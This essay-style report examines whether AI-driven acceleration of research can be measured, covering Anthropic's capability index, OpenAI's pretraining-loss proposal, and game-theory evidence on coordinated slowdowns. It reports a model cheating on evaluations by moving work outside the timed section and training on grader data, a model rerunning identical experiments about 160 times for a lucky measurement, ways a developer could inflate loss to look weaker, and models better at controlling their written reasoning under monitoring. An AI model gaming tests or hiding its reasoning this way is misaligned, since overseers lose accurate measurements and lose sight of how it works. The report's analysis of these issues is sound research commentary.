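The model also cheated in two ways Anthropic had not seen on these tests before. In one task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained on the data the grader used for scoring. Anthropic excluded those runs.

Anthropic could no longer use these tasks to rule out that the model could do research, because the model scored highly on them. Those scores did not show that it could do research either, since each task had a clear goal and an automatic score. Anthropic therefore had to rely on staff members' impressions, which it called inherently subjective, and on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking.

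### The bend in the trend

Anthropic measured the trend with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It applied Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

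Anthropic took each model's best setting and kept only those of its own models that had set a company record. It then calculated the slope ratio much as Epoch AI had done for the public index, but three times, placing the breakpoint between the two fitted lines at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. These were the lowest and highest results:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
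|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 depends on the only model after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and on the two-month gap between them. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the later slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

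Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure it precisely, and another reasonable selection could have given its strengths more or less weight. Anthropic used the benchmarks its teams already tracked, which avoids picking tests to suit a conclusion, but it acknowledged that this was still a selection.

On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scores eight or nine points above Opus 4.6, which is six or seven months' progress at 15.7 points a year. Some readers of the card concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months' progress in two, since 4.3 times two months is 8.6. Their figure is larger because it comes from the fitted line, which is steeper than a line drawn between the two scores. Even six months' progress in two is remarkable, but one model could not show whether the faster pace would last.

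### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others:

| Reason | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| People made the advances behind the jump, without much help from AI | Interviews with the staff involved | No, apart from reviewers to whom Anthropic gave more detail |
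| The jump reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed | The order of events | Yes |
| Staff who get more done do not speed up progress by the same factor | A staff survey, and an estimate of how far progress depends on researchers' output | Partly, because Anthropic published the results but not the calculation |
| Early reports of major discoveries by the model shrank on inspection | Internal follow-up | No |

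The interviews are the most important evidence. Anthropic calls them its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal research secrets. Someone who doubts the company's account therefore has little to examine. The follow-up of early reports has the same drawback. Anthropic also acknowledges that the follow-up was biased, because staff investigated claims that the model had done something important but not contributions that nobody had noticed.

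Anyone can verify that Mythos Preview did not help to build itself, but this offers little reassurance, because if AI did cause the jump, earlier and weaker models caused it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that we should then expect a more capable model to speed up research even more. In that case, the threshold might have been crossed before Mythos Preview arrived.

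### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

For the survey, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

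Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, disputed that conversion. Suppose AI is as useful as having every employee work L times as fast at everything. The essay estimates that research on better methods then speeds up by a factor of

L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where K is the growth in computing power for experiments. With L = 4 and no extra computing power, the factor is about 2.15. Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress on this estimate, and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress would therefore speed up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. Doubling it would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times, not 40.

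The exponents are rough guesses, and the essay considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The answer changes a great deal across that range:

| Exponent on labour | Pace of progress if staff work four times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With an exponent at the top of the range, a true fourfold gain would have crossed the threshold. The same formula gives Anthropic's fortyfold figure only if the exponent is about 0.25, just below the range.

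Redwood Research did not believe the fourfold gain either. It guessed that the gain was about 1.55 times, which by its formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and warned that quick reactions were unlikely to be reliable. METR, which tested a later Anthropic model, also suspected that staff had overestimated the gain.

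Anthropic's conclusion may therefore be right even if its argument is wrong. It probably used too high a productivity figure and underestimated how much productivity gains speed up progress, and the two errors roughly cancel. An exponent of 0.25 and a fourfold gain imply progress about 1.3 times as fast, close to Redwood Research's figure. But if the next survey found a tenfold gain, Anthropic's conversion would still imply that the speed of progress had less than doubled, while Redwood Research's would imply that it had much more than doubled.

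### A rule that outsiders can calculate

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold of a fivefold acceleration on the index over at least three months. They chose it as a minimum that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. The threshold does not depend on surveys or interviews.

The rate of improvement between two of a company's record-setting models is

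(new score − old score) / (time between their releases).

If the previous record-setter came out less than three months earlier, the calculation goes back to the one before it. Opus 4.6 preceded Mythos Preview by only 61 days, so the researchers used Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before. They read the AECI scores off Anthropic's chart, and for the earlier trend they took the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

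- Recent rate: (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year.
- Earlier rate: (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year.
- Ratio: 43.58 / 16.36 = 2.66.

Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6, ignoring the three-month minimum, the ratio is 3.29, also below five. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175, 30 points higher than Opus 4.5.

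A ratio of 2.66 is above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but that threshold requires the doubling to last a year. Both rules amount to a year's worth of progress beyond the old trend, or about 16 points here. Mythos Preview was about 10 points ahead of that trend, so by this measure Anthropic had covered about 60% of the distance to both thresholds in four and a half months.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers recommend fitting a trend to a fixed period, so that gradual acceleration does not keep raising the threshold, but their example uses only two models. An earlier rate below 8.7 points a year would have put the ratio above five. Epoch AI's public index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024. Its scale differs from Anthropic's, but a longer baseline could plausibly have reversed the conclusion.

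Ideally the calculation would use the dates when models became available inside the company rather than their release dates, because a developer could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. Using that date, but keeping the release date for Opus 4.5, gives a ratio of 3.9, though a fair calculation would also use an earlier date for Opus 4.5.

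The proposal also drops the need to show that AI caused the speed-up, a question only Anthropic could answer in April. The researchers argue that faster progress is a concern whatever its source, because it leaves less time to prepare defences against misuse. But outsiders still depended on the company for the scores, and a fivefold threshold would allow a developer to progress at four times its previous pace.

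### Later models on the index

If the pace really had doubled, later models would have kept climbing the steeper line. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, whereas Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. But Opus 4.7 set no record, so it could not show what was happening at the frontier. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the next record-setters have these scores:

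| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |

These figures come from a later edition of the index, so they cannot be compared with the 161 that Mythos Preview appeared to have in April. Within this edition, Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old trend as other recent models of its class. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

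At first, a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration both raise the slope ratio, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish them. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 6 points. Two months after the last model before the jump, the total gain is 8.5 points, which is 3.4 times the usual pace. After a year the gain is 21 points and the ratio is 1.4, and after two years the ratio is 1.2. A trigger set at twice the usual pace would fire immediately, but the ratio would drop below that threshold within five months. An organisation could require the ratio to stay high for six months before changing strategy, but if the acceleration was real, its response would be six months late.

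The later scores favour a one-time jump but don't prove it. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is nearly 11 points wide, which equals about eight months of progress at the old pace. It extends further up than down, as expected when few benchmarks are hard enough to set an upper limit.

The AECI can also miss a change in the skills that matter most for this threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, about a month's progress, but made a big jump on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. He guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the broad skills that raise a general index.

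Anthropic now has its own harder test, CoBench, to replace the saturated ones. A model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on CoBench than Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5.1 has the higher AECI score and staff found it somewhat more useful for such work.

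### When AI keeps the trend going

Anthropic judged that none of these models crossed the threshold. It considered Opus 5's AI research skills comparable to those of Mythos 5, and described Mythos 5.1 similarly. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

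Anthropic also said that its use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. This reveals a weakness in using the index as a screening test. A slope ratio compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, but the version of the policy that Anterola and colleagues quote compares it with what the pace would be without significant contributions from AI. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year and still does, but would now gain only 7 without AI because improvements have become harder to find. The slope ratio is 1, even though AI has more than doubled the pace. A constant slope on the index is therefore weaker evidence against AI-driven acceleration than Anthropic assumed in April.

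By the time Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November, METR had made its own estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Even with access to internal data, METR could not determine whether the pace had doubled, because the range of its estimate was too wide.

Google DeepMind faced a similar problem when its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on the company's own capability index. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Like Anthropic, Google attributed its model's above-trend score to causes other than AI, in this case more computing power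 and organisational investment.

Six weeks later the emphasis had changed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems' help in building their successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The pace may have picked up after the October report, or AI may already have been doing much of the work that kept the index on its earlier trend. An index that records only results can't show which explanation is correct.

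### What people still had to judge

The AECI measured a jump in capability that Anthropic had to explain, and this made the company less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, not because of the AECI, and says its scaling policy did not require the limit.

The most important factor in the threshold decision was Anthropic's experience of using the model. Staff had used it extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing their research. Anthropic thinks the judgement was well informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to anyone else.

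Anthropic published some of the evidence. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The company also described several of the model's failures. In one, after an attempt to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

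Outside testers saw similar strengths and weaknesses. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. METR later found Mythos 5.1 impressive on a research task with a clear score, but below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgement.

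A binding rule to change strategy when the slope ratio passed 2 would have let whoever chose the breakpoint make the decision. Anthropic introduced the measure along with the model it was used to judge, and reported results for three breakpoints without committing to one. It could fix the breakpoint before the next model is ready, and use its refits for earlier release dates to see how often the rule would have been triggered. It could also name the outside reviewers who will examine its explanation if the ratio passes 2 again, and let them publish whether they accept it.

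## Whether one number helps competitors agree and act

A company can change its own strategy on any evidence that convinces its leaders, but rivals that want to slow down together need evidence they all accept. Each must also expect the others to act on it, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind. Schelling's theory of focal points suggests that a conspicuous limit would help. Economists have tested a related idea in the laboratory.

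### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put players into groups of ten who could pay to avert a shared loss. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

To reach 150, each player can buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. If the other nine do so, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody gains by contributing less. Barrett and Dannenberg found that a known threshold made successful cooperation "virtually assured", even when players were unsure how large the loss would be.

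Cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1, so no single player gains by buying one. The ten players together gain €2 from each chip, so the group would do best to buy all 200.

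*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), a follow-up by the same two economists, tested how much uncertainty prevents cooperation. Theory predicts a dividing line between success and failure, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around it. With the payoffs above, the last expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, because €15/16 + €0.05 is about €1. A threshold range of 145 to 155 is therefore narrow enough for players to cooperate, but 140 to 160 is too wide. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about real climate thresholds enough.

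Uncertainty about the threshold also made promises less reliable. Before paying, players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, though neither was binding. They mostly did what they had said they would when the threshold was known, but when it was uncertain they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. In related experiments, groups did worst when players did not even know the odds, and did better when members showed early that they were willing to pay.

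Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, or the odds of it happening at any given level, and stating a limit to two decimal places does not change that. A company that goes slightly past an agreed limit will probably not cause a catastrophe, so it has the same reason to cheat as a player facing an uncertain threshold. Companies or governments could attach a consequence to the limit, for example by agreeing that any breach frees the others from their promises. Crossing the limit would then have a known consequence at a known point, as in the game with a threshold of 150, but only if the others could see the breach.

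### When everyone watches the same number

A shared number can also lead people to rely on it too much. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, two economists, modelled this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person in the model wants to act correctly given the true state of the world, and also to act as others do. Everyone has a private signal about the truth and sees the same public signal. Because the public signal also helps people predict what others will do, they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. That weight is

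α/(α + (1 − r)β),

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of each private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

Suppose the private signals are four times as precise as the public one (α = 1, β = 4). The most accurate estimate gives the public signal a weight of 20%, but people who care a great deal about matching others (r = 0.75) give it 50%. This raises their average squared error from 0.20 to 0.31. Without the public signal, the error would be 0.25, so in this case the shared number makes everyone's estimates less accurate.

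For AI developers, the private signals might be staff members' experience of a new model, and the public signal might be whether the model has crossed an agreed limit. A company might continue despite worrying results from its own tests because the model is still within the limit and rivals are continuing too.

This argument is weaker than the example suggests. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that more public information helps for most plausible parameter values in Morris and Shin's model. Morris and Shin also assume that society gains nothing from coordination itself, but a joint slowdown depends on coordination. A somewhat inaccurate limit that several companies keep to could therefore be better than accurate private judgements that none of them dares to act on alone.

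### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a candidate for the shared number. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50%, and 0.11 for one given 90%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

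In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that techniques for building AI mostly use intelligence that comes from a single process. He published OpenAI's losses as a first step towards shared safety standards, even though they show competitors where the company stands. Under the proposal, as summarised by Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

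*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives Pachocki's reasons. Loss summarises many abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks. It can provide warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well and may carry its own risks.

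Pachocki also linked particular losses to what models could do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. But he bases this forecast on only a few models, and it depends on new abilities continuing to appear as loss falls. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

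Competitors may have little time to agree on a limit at a loss of 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In November an unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old pace.

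On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the limits would change over time, that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, and that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity does not itself measure a model's lead over people, so someone would still have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which lead.

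### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own losses. His main objection was that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures, which come from a later edition of the index than the scores Anthropic published for Mythos Preview:

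| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

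These comparisons count against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using loss with other measurements. They also come mostly from a period when OpenAI was improving its models by other means. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. When loss fell substantially, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra, the AECI score rose substantially too.

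The two kinds of measure also diverge in 2026. Cotra and Denain's figures imply that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February as before. METR estimates a four- to tenfold increase, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. A trigger set to fire when the pace of progress doubles would have fired on loss but not on either index.

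METR's researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in an unfinished research note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and both indices let them write as much as they need. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could have kept rising steadily while the loss suddenly fell faster.

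gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and a trigger meant to detect AI speeding up its own development would have given a false alarm. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and METR thinks part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

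A cap on loss would become less strict as developers improved the rest of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly this happens, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. The first rate is 52% of the second, so a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

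At that rate, a cap that allows models up to 180 on the ECI today would allow models up to about 194 in two years. Developers would need to tighten it regularly or combine it with a limit on the index. Ivanov doubts that his estimate would transfer reliably to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into other methods. He also points out that halving the pace might still be worthwhile, and may even be the right amount of slowing.

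### Making a model look worse

Companies normally want their models to score well, but a cap would give them a reason to want a bad score. Kaplan argues that it would be very easy to make loss look worse. A developer could change how quickly it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, use a different training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model is used to. Each could raise the reported loss without weakening the finished model. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so the company would lose nothing commercially.

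A developer could make its model appear weaker with a small change to the model's output probabilities. If it took 5% of the probability and spread it evenly over every possible token, the correct token would keep about 95% of its old probability, so the loss would rise by about −ln 0.95, or 0.05. The loss of OpenAI's internal November model would rise from 0.732 to about 0.78, making it appear weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it would still rank the tokens in the same order. An auditor would catch a trick this crude, but might have trouble telling some of Kaplan's examples from ordinary engineering decisions.

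Kaplan thinks an index of finished models is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This seems right for released models, but a company could weaken an internal model without disappointing customers. Testers can also lower a score by choosing a less capable harness, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An index would give outsiders more ways to notice a false score, since they can test the public version themselves.

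### Which part of training is riskier

Kaplan also thinks that limiting only pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would have a reason to take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Reinforcement learning optimises a model for rewards, so if a developer defines a reward badly, the model can learn to pursue a high score in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments and has linked some recent misbehaviour to faulty ones.

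For evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. On an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model did worst:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He reads this as a sign that a stronger pretrained model learns more general lessons from alignment training. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model and does not directly test what happens when a company increases reinforcement learning.

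OpenAI worries more about stronger pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he argues that the models that monitor other models will improve too, and that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier. No published experiment settles the disagreement. If Kaplan is right, a loss cap could lead companies to take more dangerous steps while staying within the agreed limit.

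### Where the two companies agree

The disagreement is smaller than a choice between loss and an index. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and he would keep it as an early warning. He would track it alongside four other things:

- the abilities of the finished model, for example on the ECI;
- how well models evade monitoring in tests designed for that purpose;
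- how much AI accelerates AI research;
- how much of that research still has people involved.

This is a dashboard, and it brings back the problem of discretion unless the companies also agree how to respond when the measures conflict. In 2026, for example, they would have had to decide whether a sharp fall in loss justified a pause when the ECI showed no acceleration.

Both companies have also agreed to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's and can test unreleased models. This access may matter more than the choice of measure. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had an AECI score of 186.3, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, had 179.4. An internal model from August already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2. If outsiders checked a limit only when a company released a model, the company could use a more capable one internally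 for months before they noticed.

Reactions outside the two companies mostly favoured publishing the figures but were divided on using them as a limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around. Mowshowitz considers it highly useful but thinks it misses at least half the picture because it covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. He also repeats a warning from Kaplan's reply that companies could use the time before a limit rises to find better training methods, and then advance quickly.

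The exchange is some evidence that a single number helps rivals respond to each other. On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but that it had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Anthropic published its losses, its index scores and a list of measures it would accept. Pachocki's number gave Anthropic something specific to match and dispute. So far, though, the companies have shared data but have not agreed on a limit.

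### Using the same ruler

A shared limit would also require a shared test, which does not yet exist. OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed sample of its own code, and Anthropic used different data. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, so every Claude model would already be far past a limit of 0.70 set on OpenAI's scale. Neither company can adopt the other's number until someone tests both sets of models on the same text.

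Even on the same text, average losses can be misleading if the companies split it into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another's splits it into 200 tokens and its model averages 1.00. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction in his study.

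The choice of text could matter too. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's use of code may exaggerate recent progress, because newer models train on more of it. Ivanov found that his main result changed little whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This eases the concern for open-weight models, but the leading companies would still need a private sample from an independent body, since OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen data.

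Mowshowitz thinks comparisons across companies can wait, because changes within one company's models are already informative. Each developer could set a limit using its own scale, which would be quicker. But the companies would then have no common limit, and each would have to trust that its rivals' limits were equally strict.

Lawmakers have already tried a number that is easier to compare, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the models that need the strictest safety rules. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods had made each operation more productive. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

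The 10²⁶ computing threshold was easy to understand, but after a few years it no longer identified the most capable models. Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it falls when companies improve pretraining methods as well as when they use more computing power. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred loss to computing power for this reason. But loss does not capture improvements in later training, so a fixed loss limit would also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly.

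Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for such a rule. The rule must substantially slow progress, it must still work when companies try to get round it, and reasonable experts must largely agree on what it covers. They note that a rule that covered everything an AI company does would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower definition, even though it is harder to apply, because it lets companies use the remaining computing power for safety research.

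Loss does well on the last of these requirements if everyone uses the same test. It is less good at preventing evasion, and Ivanov's estimate suggests that a cap would only partly slow progress. A composite index of finished models would cover more of the progress and be harder to manipulate, but the companies would have to agree on benchmarks, weights and an edition before they could agree on a limit. They could use loss to decide when to begin closer testing and an index to decide whether a model may go further. They could then still argue about the index, but it would be difficult for them to postpone the tests.

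### Slowing down without a trigger

Anthropic acted without an agreed measure. On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

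In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because smaller-scale research at Anthropic was continuing and the announcement did not bind other companies. The estimate excludes any progress Anthropic might make on security and alignment during the six weeks.

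The delay could matter more as a signal to competitors, but only if they respond to it. In the threshold experiments, groups did better when members showed early that they would contribute, and a company that gives up six weeks of training has sacrificed more than one that publishes a pledge.

Coefficient Giving's expansion also relied on judgement, unlike OpenAI's pause over Astra, which followed a written threshold. Leaders can evidently act before anyone agrees on a number, and Anthropic would have lost time if it had needed to settle the argument about loss first.

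Rivals cannot easily coordinate with Anthropic when its decision to delay rests on its own judgement. They do not know what evidence would make Anthropic delay again, or what they could do to make it wait longer. Anthropic could have promised to extend the delay for as long as independent evaluators confirmed that its main competitors were keeping to the same limit. Competitors would then have had a reason to join, and Anthropic could have resumed training if they did not.
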